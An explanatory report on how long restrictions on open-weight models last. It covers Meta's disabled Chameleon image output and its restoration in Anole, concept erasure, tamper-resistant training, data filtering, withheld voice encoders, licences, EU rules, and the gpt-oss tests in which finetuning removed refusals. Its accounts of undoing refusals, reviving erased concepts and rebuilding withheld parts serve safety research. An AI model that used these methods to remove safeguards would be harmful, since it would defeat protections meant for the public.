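Restoring Chameleon's image output took little compute because the restriction was in the last layer and the backbone still had most of the ability to generate images. Developers can also restrict other parts of an open-weight model. How long a restriction lasts depends mainly on what the developer leaves in the download.

| Location of the restriction | What the download still contains | What it takes to restore the behaviour |
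|---|---|---|
| Inference code | The complete ability | Editing the program |
| Output rows | The backbone's share of the ability | Training one linear layer on examples |
| Trained refusals | The knowledge behind the refused answers | A small finetune |
| Knowledge removed after training | Often much of the knowledge, in suppressed form | Finetuning, sometimes even on unrelated data |
| Knowledge never learned | Related knowledge only | Teaching the missing part from new data |
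| Component never shipped | Everything except that component | Building or obtaining a substitute |

### Inference code, output rows and refusals

A restriction in the inference code leaves the weights complete, so anyone who can edit the program can remove it. Chameleon's logit masks are one example. Watermarking, which hides a signal in audio or pictures to mark them as AI-generated, is often another. Kyutai, a French AI lab, left watermarking out of an open speech model partly because it "can easily be deactivated for open source models".

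Abnormal output rows take some training to repair, but a developer can't make the repair much harder by damaging the rows further, because finetuning on a few thousand images reaches the same result from any starting values. Even if Meta had deleted the image rows from the file, outsiders could have added 8,192 new ones and trained those.

A model that refuses a request usually still has the knowledge to answer it, and small finetunes weaken refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, and found none whose refusals withstood every kind of tampering tried.

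### Concept erasure in image generators

Some developers try to remove the knowledge itself after training. For image generators, researchers call this concept erasure. Developers want the model to stop drawing guns, for example, or imitating a certain painter's style, but to draw everything else as before.

Much of this work uses Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model predicts the noise in a picture, guided by the prompt. Let $\epsilon_0(c)$ be the original model's prediction for a prompt with the unwanted concept, and $\epsilon_0(\varnothing)$ its prediction for an empty prompt. One approach trains the model to answer the unwanted prompt with

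$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_0(\varnothing) - \lambda\,[\epsilon_0(c) - \epsilon_0(\varnothing)]$$

The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt moves the image. The minus sign makes the model move the image in the opposite direction, and $\lambda$ sets how far. This training changes how the model responds to the word "gun", but the formula does not require the model to lose the features it previously used to draw guns.

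In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased the concept "gun" from Stable Diffusion with seven methods, then finetuned each resulting model on four pictures of a dog. One of their finetuning techniques was DreamBooth, which teaches an image generator a new subject from a handful of pictures. The table shows results for five of the erasure methods before and after DreamBooth. The "attack success" columns give the basic rate at which the tests still produced the erased concept, and the "adversarial" columns give the rate under an attack that searches for prompts to revive it.

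| Erasure method | Attack success before | Attack success after | Adversarial before | Adversarial after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE (Li and colleagues) | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

Finetuning on four pictures of one subject brought back some ability to draw another, just as four faces let Anole draw camels. The basic rates are all multiples of two percentage points, which would fit a test with 50 prompts, so a change from 8 to 10 percent could be a single picture, but the rises for ESD and Co-Erasing are too large for that. Finetuning did not help every attack, since the rate for ESD fell from 47 to 24 percent on a third test, which also involves searching for revealing prompts.

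Li and colleagues designed SHACE to last longer. Stable Diffusion, like a transformer, has attention heads, which gather information from other positions. The team identified 30 heads whose outputs barely change in ordinary finetuning. They froze these heads during erasure because, they reasoned, later finetuning tends to preserve and reuse them, so an erasure stored there would be easy to disturb.

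Their comparison only partly supports this reasoning. Without frozen heads, attack success rose from 0 to 34 percent after DreamBooth. It reached 6 percent with the 30 most stable heads frozen, and 4 percent with either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones frozen. Freezing heads helped, but choosing the stable ones mattered mainly in the adversarial test, where attack success was 16 percent, compared with 42 and 38 percent for the other two choices.

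The dog pictures are a mild test because they have nothing to do with guns. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), finetuning on randomly selected celebrity photographs also brought back an erased concept. Someone who wants the concept back can train on pictures of it. In *Erased or Dormant* (2025), DreamBooth training of this kind restored erased concepts, which suggests that erasure had often left the underlying representations largely intact. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE, like other parameter-editing methods, gives no general guarantee against such deliberate relearning.

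### Training a model to resist finetuning

A developer can also include the expected attack in the training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) did this with a method called TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They tried to remove specialist knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a text model from Meta, and to prevent finetuning from restoring it.

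They first trained the model so that its internal activations on texts about these subjects resembled random vectors. Then came 750 rounds of simulated attacks. In each round, the training program finetuned the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measured the result. It then adjusted the weights from before the attack so that similar attacks would do worse. With $\theta$ for the weights, the whole objective is

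$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term, averaged over different attacks, is small when the attacked model still lacks the knowledge. The second is small when the unattacked model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two $\lambda$ factors set how much each term counts.

When Tamirisa and colleagues used an $L_{\text{TR}}$ that rewarded high prediction error after the attack, the model learned to make the attacker's error rise sharply in the first few steps, but the error soon fell again. An $L_{\text{TR}}$ that rewarded uncertain predictions eventually blocked the simulated attacks from beginning to end.

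The knowledge scores come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25 percent. The fourth column is an average over up to 26 finetuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The last column is accuracy on unrelated subjects.

| Subject | Original model | After TAR | After TAR and attacks | Unrelated subjects, before and after TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
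| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

RMU, an established method for making a model unlearn a subject, reduced accuracy on biology to 31.2 percent, but the attacks raised it back to 64.9 percent. TAR resisted the attacks much better on average, but it lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 percentage points.

An average overstates how well a safeguard holds, because an attacker can try many times and keep the best result. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original attacks on an updated TAR model, running each five times with different random seeds. In the best run of each attack, the model scored more than 60 percent on the biology test, close to the unprotected model's score. Small changes to the training settings made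 the attacks succeed more reliably.

Qi and colleagues also found that in the attacks TAR resisted, the first training steps were so large that they damaged the model. Steadier training avoided the problem. Much of the safeguard's effect was to make finetuning unstable without removing the knowledge.

Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the original tests had missed. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.4 percent to under 5 percent. The model also often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is. They concluded that developers should state exactly which attacks a safeguard is meant to resist, not that durable safeguards are impossible.

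Later results support this. TAR was one of the five defences in the models Hossain and colleagues tested. Circuit breaking, another defence, scrambles a model's activations on unwanted subjects. In work described below, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that it quickly lost its effect when they finetuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

### Knowledge the model never learned

If removing knowledge from a trained model leaves too much behind, a developer can instead keep it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove texts related to dangerous biology.

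The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list. A small language model then evaluated the content of documents with at least two of those terms, which made up a little over 8 percent of the main collection. A stricter version deleted all of these documents. The two-stage filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power spent on training, and models trained on filtered data did about as well on other subjects as the model trained on unfiltered data.

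The team then finetuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. Finetuning on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject, because they had no suppressed knowledge for unrelated training to restore.

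The protection is still modest in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, and the forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost at around $200. The post also points out that no one will pay more to undo a safeguard than it costs to train an equivalent model from scratch, which limits the protection any safeguard can offer. It estimates that this training cost would fall by a factor of 2.7 over three years if only hardware improves, and by a factor of about 74 if training methods also improve.

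O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. They report that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Data is hardly an obstacle for image output, because Chameleon's public tokenizer turns any photograph into a training example.

Filtering also has limits unrelated to finetuning. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood finetuning and a helpful passage together. Filtering also seems to work poorly against general tendencies such as toxic language. They suspect this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can produce rude text without learning any particular fact.

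### How much filtering slows an attacker

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens because a document that is harmless as a whole can still contain a few unwanted sentences. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

The experiments filtered medical tokens in two ways. In the first, called loss masking, the model still reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing computing power by a factor of about 30. Both factors grew with model size.

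The factor of 7,000 describes the model before anyone attacks it, so it doesn't measure how well the restriction resists finetuning. A filtered model has already learned grammar, reasoning and related subjects such as biology, and an attacker can use all the finetuning to teach it what is missing. To measure how much finetuning this takes, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, finetuned filtered models on medical articles from the PubMed database until the models predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did.

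| Protection, in models with 1 billion parameters | Finetuning tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The last row shows Glarou and Jaggi's own method. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical texts, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The attack then needed twenty times the resources, with little effect on the model's performance on general text. In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, it needed only three times the resources. The method's advantage therefore grew with model size, although they used slightly different settings for the largest model.

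These numbers aren't directly comparable to the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, though they look far worse for filtering. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model had to predict medical prose as well as the unfiltered one, which depends partly on vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of specialist facts, in larger models trained on far more text. A small model may need much less finetuning to predict medical prose than a larger one needs to relearn the facts.

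Even 2.09 million tokens is only about a third of the image tokens in Anole's training set. An attack requires more finetuning against suppression during pretraining than against filtering alone, but at this size the amount is still small.

### Speech models without a voice encoder

A developer can leave out a part that a model needs instead of changing what the model has learned. Several developers of open speech models have done this to prevent voice cloning, in which a model imitates a person's voice from a short recording.

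ByteDance released MegaTTS 3, a model that reads text aloud, on 22 March 2025, according to its PyPI project description. To imitate a voice, the model needs a numerical description of it, which an encoder computes from a recording. ByteDance withheld the encoder, citing security. Users could instead send the company a recording and receive the description to use on their own computers, which let the company check each voice first.

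The restriction did not last. Hugging Face's demonstration page *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning* lets visitors clone voices with an unofficial encoder, which it credits to a user called ACoderPassBy. The page describes the result as far from the best available but good enough for some purposes. drbaph published *MegaTTS3-WaveVAE*, a package with the missing encoder and the rest of the model, apparently about four months after the original release.

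It is unclear how ACoderPassBy obtained or built the encoder, but publishing one half of such a pair generally helps people rebuild the other. A public decoder turns descriptions into sound, so people can use it to generate any number of matching examples for training an encoder.

Kyutai took the same approach in July 2025 with its 1.6-billion-parameter speech model, which bases its voice on a ten-second sample. Kyutai withheld the network that processes the sample so that people's voices would be "only cloned consensually". Instead, Kyutai (2025) provided hundreds of ready-made voices as pre-computed embeddings. It is unclear whether anyone has rebuilt the missing network.

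Kyutai withheld only some forms of voice cloning. A smaller Kyutai model can imitate a voice if the user places a recording at the start of the sequence. It scored 74.9 percent for speaker similarity, against 80.9 percent for the main model. Kyutai considered this safe to publish because existing open models were about as good.

Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* describes Pocket TTS, a model released in January 2026 that runs on the user's own machine and can clone a voice from any recording. Voice cloning was becoming common in open models by then. Willison's *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced* describes a release that needs only three seconds of audio. Kyutai required users to request access to Pocket TTS's cloning weights and offered a separate version without them. OpenEnsemble, an outside project, then republished the cloning weights without the request form, as their licence allowed. An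 access requirement on open weights therefore works only until someone with access shares the files.

### Withholding Chameleon's image decoder

Meta could have left the image decoder out of the Chameleon download. An outsider could still have trained a substitute with the public encoder and codebook. In the simplest version, the new decoder $D$ minimises

$$\sum_x \lVert D(C[s(x)]) - x \rVert^2$$

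where $x$ is a picture, $s(x)$ its 1,024 codes and $C[s(x)]$ the matching codebook vectors. Squared error alone tends to give blurred pictures, so developers usually add terms that reward sharp and realistic detail. Jovanović and colleagues, who retrained Chameleon's decoder for their watermarking experiments, show that a decoder can adapt while the codes stay fixed. They started from Meta's decoder, however, so their work says little about the cost of starting from nothing.

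A substitute decoder would have to generate the fine detail that the image codes leave out, and early versions might do badly on faces or lettering. Training one from scratch would probably take more than the four GPU-hours Anole's developers used to finetune the image rows. Withholding the decoder could therefore have been a greater obstacle, for a short time, than disabling those rows.

Using both measures would not have made either one stronger. The loss for the image rows is computed from token numbers, not pixels, so an outsider can retrain the rows without a decoder. Someone else can train the decoder without changing the language model. The total work is the sum of the two jobs, not their product, and each job has to succeed only once before everyone can download the result. Judging by MegaTTS 3, the delay might have been a few months.

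Withholding the decoder would have had a small downside for Meta. kowaides wanted to test what the tokenizer preserves of a picture, which requires a decoder, and Alpha-VLLM used the published decoder for Lumina-mGPT. Both would have had to wait for a substitute.

### Retraining Chameleon's backbone

Developers could have disabled image output more thoroughly by finetuning the backbone until its hidden states no longer helped predict the next patch. This is hard to do without harming the model's ability to read images.

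A transformer's structure offers a partial solution, because the final hidden state at a position inside a picture is used only to predict the next token. The model doesn't use it to process later text, since attention in each layer uses the output of the layer below at earlier positions. In principle, Meta could have trained the last layer to produce useless hidden states inside pictures and normal ones everywhere else, without affecting captions.

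But that protection would be weak, because an outsider could retrain the last layer or attach a new output head to the layer beneath it, where much of the information would still be available. To prevent this, Meta would have had to remove the information from lower layers too, which the model uses to recognize what a picture shows. The further down Meta removed it, the greater the risk to image understanding would have been.

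Anole's developers disabled both image input and image output when they finetuned the whole model on text alone. They do not report trying to restore either, so it is unknown whether the abilities were gone or only suppressed.

Results from concept erasure and TAR suggest that if Meta had trained the model not to produce images, moderate finetuning would have restored much of that ability, and that making the removal more durable would have reduced accuracy elsewhere. This is an extrapolation, because those experiments removed single concepts or subjects, whereas Meta would have been removing a whole kind of output. Such a broad ability may be harder to remove without affecting others, but it may also take more training to restore.

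### Training Chameleon without image prediction

Meta could also have trained a model that reads images but never learns to predict them. The training loss would simply leave out every position at which the correct next token is an image token:

$$L = -\sum_{n:\, t_n \notin I} \log p(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

Pictures would still be in the sequence, and the model would learn from them whatever helps it predict the surrounding text. This is the loss masking procedure from Rathi and Radford's experiments. Unlike filtering by topic, it needs no classifier that might miss some tokens, because a program can recognise each image token by its number.

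An outsider would then have to teach the model to generate images, starting from image rows that had never received a positive example. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so hidden states that describe the patches so far would still give some clue to the next one. Rathi and Radford had a similar concern that loss masking may let a model form useful representations of tokens it never learns to predict. Retraining only the image rows might therefore produce plausible textures, but probably not a specific object on request. No one is known to have tried this on a model like Chameleon.

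Irmiger and colleagues used 1,500 GH200 hours on a text model with 3 billion parameters, which gives a rough idea of how much compute teaching the rest would take. A version of Chameleon that could already read images might need less, but its backbone is more than twice as large. The total would probably be hundreds of times Anole's four GPU-hours, which is too much for a casual attempt but feasible for a well-equipped laboratory.

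This measure would also have been the most expensive for Meta, which wanted a model with image output for its own research and would have had to pay for pretraining twice. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter and token. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need 4.2 × 10²³ operations, or around 900,000 processor-hours on A100s running at 40 percent of their top speed. The 34B model would have needed almost five times as much.

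The text-only version should have been easier to train, because the instability that Meta's researchers struggled with during pretraining did not occur in their test versions without image generation.

Meta could have trained a single model more cheaply by leaving out image prediction for most of the run and saving a copy for release. It could then have added the image loss terms and continued training its private version. The private model would have had less training on image generation and might have produced worse images than the original Chameleon. Meta would also have had to decide before pretraining that the public model should not generate images, whereas it could damage the image rows of a finished model shortly before release at almost no cost.

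## What a disabled output adds to the safety of an open release

Disabling the image-token output rows took Meta almost no effort, and outsiders could restore them with only slightly more. Whether disabling them made the release safer depends on who would have misused the generated images and what other tools those people already had.

### The first twenty days

Meta released Chameleon on 18 June 2024, and the Anole paper is dated 8 July, 20 days later. The Align-Anything group published its own restored model on 12 September, 86 days after the release. Critics of disabling image output can point to how quickly it was restored, the low cost of restoring it, and the evidence that most of the ability was still in the published weights.

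*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gives a price of $1.80 for an hour on a cloud A100 in February 2024. At that price, Anole's four GPU-hours cost about $7. This excludes failed attempts and the developers' time, which was probably the larger expense.

The twenty-day delay probably overstates how hard it was to restore image output, since the final training run took half an hour. Some of the delay may have come from waiting for basic software. Chern and colleagues thank the contributors to a patch for Hugging Face's library and call the patch "crucial" for their training code. Another group would not need to repeat this work, because Anole's developers published their code and data along with the weights.

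A delay is useful only if someone uses the time. Three weeks is very short for the detection and mitigation research that Meta hoped to encourage. Jovanović and colleagues' study of watermarks for Chameleon's images, for example, did not appear until 2025. Meta also did not announce any safeguard that it needed the extra weeks to finish.

### Who the restriction still stopped

Most people who download a model never retrain it, so the disabled output stopped them from generating images. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of people who might misuse open weights. Ordinary users run existing programs and copy published tricks. Skilled developers can finetune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model, and the best-equipped groups have resources comparable to those of the model's developer.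 Anole's training run fits on one machine with eight processors, so a skilled developer could have done it, although finding the fault in the output head took some insight.

Tse and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, also point out that ordinary users don't have to make such changes themselves, because they can download a version that someone more skilled has modified. Once Anole's weights were online, anyone with a suitable computer could download them instead of Chameleon's and generate images.

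The restriction's one lasting effect is that people who use Meta's official version don't get images by accident, so someone building a text-only tool with it has no images to check. A logit mask on the image tokens provides the same protection.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the people who never switch to the restored version. Let $m$ be the harm per day that working image output would add beyond existing tools, $T$ the number of days until a restored version appears, and $H$ the whole period of interest. Let $s$ be the share of this harm that the restriction still prevents after day $T$. If $m$ stays constant, the share of harm prevented over the whole period is

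$$\frac{mT + s\,m\,(H-T)}{mH} = \frac{T}{H} + s\left(1 - \frac{T}{H}\right)$$

With $T$ at 20 days and $H$ at two years, the delay alone prevents 2.7 percent of the harm. If the restriction also prevents a tenth of the harm after that, the total is 12 percent, and if it prevents half, the total is 51 percent.

There is no known measurement of $s$ for Chameleon. It is probably low for deliberate misuse, because people who want to make harmful pictures have a reason to look for a model that works. It may be higher for people who would have tried something harmful on impulse if the feature had been available. Both versions are free to download, so even those people face only a small obstacle.

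The formula gives a share of the added harm, so if $m$ is close to zero, even a lasting restriction prevents very little harm. The size of $m$ depends on what other image generators people could use.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues call the harm that a model adds beyond existing technology its marginal risk. Their method for assessing it has six steps:

1. Name the threat and the people behind it.
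2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete.

Kapoor and colleagues analysed one threat that bears directly on image output, the making of sexual images of real people without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop and face-swapping programs, and users of one bot on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image generators made the problem worse. Users can finetune them to depict a particular person, and non-experts can easily use the finetuned model once someone shares it. The safeguards are also easy to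 remove. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk here and that defending against it seems hard. They found the added risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities.

This finding supports Meta's decision less than it first appears to, because it compares a world with open image generators to one without them, and such generators were already widespread by June 2024. Many of the well-known ones could run on an iPhone or a MacBook, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Chameleon was harder to run and took nearly three minutes per picture even on a data-centre processor. Someone who wanted sexual images of a particular person had easier tools, which remained available when Meta withheld Chameleon's image output.

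As feasible defences, Kapoor and colleagues instead recommend acting against the distribution of models made specifically for such images and against the spread of the images themselves, for example through coordinated takedowns on social media.

A serious objection to judging releases only by marginal risk is that each developer can point to the models already available and say that one more adds little, while the total risk keeps growing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of the company's own open models, warns that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels without any single large step, so developers should consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues likewise advise developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time.

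The objection matters most when a new model is close to the best available, because releasing such models increases the total ability in circulation. A model that makes worse pictures than people can already generate adds little.

### Anole's pictures and other open generators

The available scores put Chameleon in this second position. On GenEval, even the version that Meta withheld scored slightly below Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022. It scored higher than LlamaGen, another 2024 model that generates images as token sequences, for which Chern and colleagues list 0.32. Chameleon was thus competitive with a model of its own type, but not with the diffusion models that most people used.

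Anole as first released has no published score, but its developers' choices give some indication of its quality. They needed good training pictures for *Thinking with Generated Images* and made many of them with Flux1-dev, a separate generator that Black Forest Labs published in 2024. When they used Anole for a first attempt, they had a related Flux model improve it. They evidently considered Flux better at making pictures than their own model.

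The gap had grown by 2026, although the 0.94 on GenEval in *RAISE* exaggerates the difference between the underlying models because it comes from revising each picture repeatedly.

GenEval also doesn't measure how realistic faces look or how closely they resemble a real person, which matter more for a convincing fake photograph than what it does measure. The scores make it unlikely that Anole was a better tool for deepfakes than the alternatives, but a direct test would need pictures of people and human judges.

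The one thing Anole could do that ordinary image generators could not was alternate between text and pictures in an answer, which might help someone produce illustrated disinformation. But the same person could write the article with a language model and make the pictures with a separate generator, which takes a little more work and gives better images. So $m$ in the calculation above was probably small from the beginning for most kinds of misuse.

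### Research that needed image output

Alternating text and pictures was more valuable for research because few other open models could do it. A fair comparison has to include such benefits. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not compare marginal benefits with marginal risks, or account for what society loses when a developer withholds a model.

In *Thinking with Generated Images*, the researchers wanted a model to make intermediate pictures while it worked on a difficult request. They found that many open models described as unified could produce either text or images, but not a mixture. Anole could mix the two, and it used 1,024 tokens per picture, which kept the total manageable for several pictures. It could also use existing training software for language models.

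One version of the model learned to draw the requested objects separately before combining them. It drew two requested objects correctly in 57 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent for Anole after additional training on ordinary pictures. On DPG-Bench, a test with more detailed prompts, its score rose from 58.3 to 68.4. In the version that criticises its own pictures, the second attempt raised the overall GenEval score from 0.45 to 0.48. Counting did not improve, with 24 percent correct before the criticism and 23 percent after.

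Some of the first version's gain may come from the Flux pictures in its training data, which the comparison model was not trained on. The experiment still shows that a model with this structure can use its own pictures as steps towards a better picture, and nobody could have run that experiment on Meta's text-only release.

*YoChameleon* (2025) describes another kind of research that requires image output. The method uses three to five pictures of a subject, such as a pet, to teach a multimodal model to answer questions about that subject and draw it in new settings. Someone could also use it to make fake pictures of a particular person. This risk was not new either, because similar methods such as DreamBooth already existed for Stable Diffusion.

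Supporters of Meta's approach can point out that the restricted release still let researchers study the model's text and image understanding, and that its weights were good enough as a starting point for new image generators such as Orthus and Lumina-mGPT. But the restricted release did not support safety research on image output. Peng and colleagues had to leave image output out of their tests of Chameleon, and Jovanović and colleagues could do their research only with the withheld weights.

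Much of the research on detection and mitigation for pictures needs a model that can generate them. One solution is to share the full weights with selected researchers, as Meta did with the watermarking team. Tse and colleagues recommend such structured access for risky models, but it lets the developer decide who may investigate its model. Several members of the watermarking team worked at Meta. A group without such contacts had to use a restored version or restore one itself.

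### Terms against enabling disabled functions

Meta backed its technical measures with legal terms. The Chameleon Research License allows users to modify the model and distribute derivative works for noncommercial research if they comply with its other terms. One of those terms forbids using software or other means to get around safety measures "or to enable functionality disabled by Meta". It also forbids helping others to do so. Meta's acceptable use policy for Chameleon repeats the ban in almost the same words.

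It is arguable whether this ban covers Anole. Meta had trained Chameleon to produce images and released it in a form that did not, which fits the ordinary meaning of a disabled function. But the licence does not list disabled functions, and Meta announced that it was "not releasing" an image generation model, which sounds more like leaving something out. Anole's developers also trained new output embeddings on their own data, so they could describe the result as a derivative work of the kind the licence permits. Only a court or an agreement between the parties could settle the question.

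Chern and colleagues write that Anole is for research only and that its weights "follow the same license as Chameleon". This matches Meta's condition that derivative works be distributed under the original terms. Oddly, it means Anole's users accept a ban on enabling disabled functions for a model in which image output already works. The developers openly described their method in detail and thanked Meta's Chameleon team for publishing the model.

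If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. This can influence a university or company with a reputation and a legal department, but it has little effect on an anonymous user who means to cause harm. As Kapoor and colleagues note, such restrictions are hard to enforce and easy to ignore, and a developer cannot recall copies people already have.

Meta's use policy also bans sexual content, the exploitation of children and the impersonation of people without their consent. Since these bans already cover harmful pictures, the ban on enabling disabled functions adds little protection against people who make them. It mainly affects people who would restore image output for harmless purposes, including researchers.

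The terms do help show who is responsible. Kapoor and colleagues observe that the division of responsibility between the developer and the users of an open model is unclear and lacks established norms. When a developer has disabled an output and forbidden others to enable it, anyone who enables it does so deliberately. Anole's developers acknowledged part of this responsibility by warning that they had not made its image output safe. Harmful pictures from Anole also come from a version of the model that Meta did not publish, which may protect Meta's reputation without reducing the number of such pictures.

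### European rules for modified models

A developer's licence does not determine who has legal duties. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks.

The type of output a model can generate helps determine whether it counts as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images from text or video from text. A model that meets both conditions can still fall outside the definition if it handles only a narrow range of tasks.

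Training Chameleon 7B took an estimated 4.2 × 10²³ operations. The released version generates text, so it meets both conditions without image output, and neither disabling nor restoring that output changed its status. The result could differ for a model that generates only images. If its developer disabled image output, its only output on the Commission's list, the model would no longer meet the second condition until someone restored that output.

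The law can treat people who modify a model as its providers. Under the Commission's general principle, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, the Commission checks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For Chameleon 7B, a third is about 1.4 × 10²³ operations.

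The guidelines include a formula for estimating the operations $C$ from the hardware:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

Here $N$ is the number of processors, $L$ the running time in seconds, $H$ the top speed of one processor and $U$ the share of that speed achieved. In an example with A100s, the Commission sets $H$ to 300 trillion operations per second and $U$ to 0.5. With these values, Anole's eight processors performed $8 \times 1{,}800 \times 3 \times 10^{14} \times 0.5 \approx 2.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations in half an hour.

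| Modification of Chameleon 7B | Estimated operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anole, image rows only | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0015% |
| Lumina-mGPT 7B, whole model | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 2% |
| Threshold (one third of the original training) | 1.4 × 10²³ | 100% |

Anole's developers would have needed about 65,000 times as much computing power to reach the threshold. Someone who cannot find or estimate the original model's figure may use a third of 10²³ instead, provided that model does not have systemic risk. Anole's training used about 1/15,000 of that amount. Even Lumina-mGPT is far below both limits.

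The practical test and the principle behind it therefore lead to different conclusions. A model that could only write and can now also draw has arguably gained a significant capability. The Commission reasonably expects a modification that uses a third of the original computing power to bring about a significant change, but it doesn't follow that a modification using much less changes little. Chameleon had already acquired most of its image ability during Meta's pretraining, so Anole's developers could add image output with very little further computation.

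The guidelines leave some room for exceptions, since they are not binding, the European Commission calls the threshold indicative, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission words the rule more narrowly in its *General FAQ*, where modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold.

If Anole's developers counted as providers, their duties would cover only the modification. They would have to document the finetuning, have a copyright policy for the 5,859 pictures and publish a summary of those pictures. They would not have to test whether the pictures Anole generates are safe, because the Act requires risk assessment only for models with systemic risk. It presumes that risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and both sizes of Chameleon took far fewer.

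The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if free of charge, so a release by a university group may fall outside it. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but Chameleon and Anole would not qualify because their licences limit them to research.

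Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers do not add to the duties that small modifiers have under the Act. A disabled output can show who enabled it, but under the Commission's test that person will usually have no duties as a provider.

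### Testing the model that others could make

If outsiders can restore a disabled output for a few dollars, a safety test of the restricted version is weak evidence of how safe the release is. Wallace and colleagues make the same criticism of tests that measure how often an open language model refuses harmful requests. These tests cover only the published version, but a determined attacker will finetune it.

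OpenAI followed this reasoning before it released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including finetuning. OpenAI asked whether attackers could raise the larger model to the level of ability it classes as "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

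Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired answers, to train gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero and its other abilities stayed intact. They then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking exercises with a terminal.

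Testing the published version of a model can be misleading. On a set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the finetuning, it scored higher than the human experts, whose baseline was about 20 percent. A test of Chameleon's image output would have been misleading too, since the released model would have produced no harmful pictures but the restored model could have produced some within three weeks.

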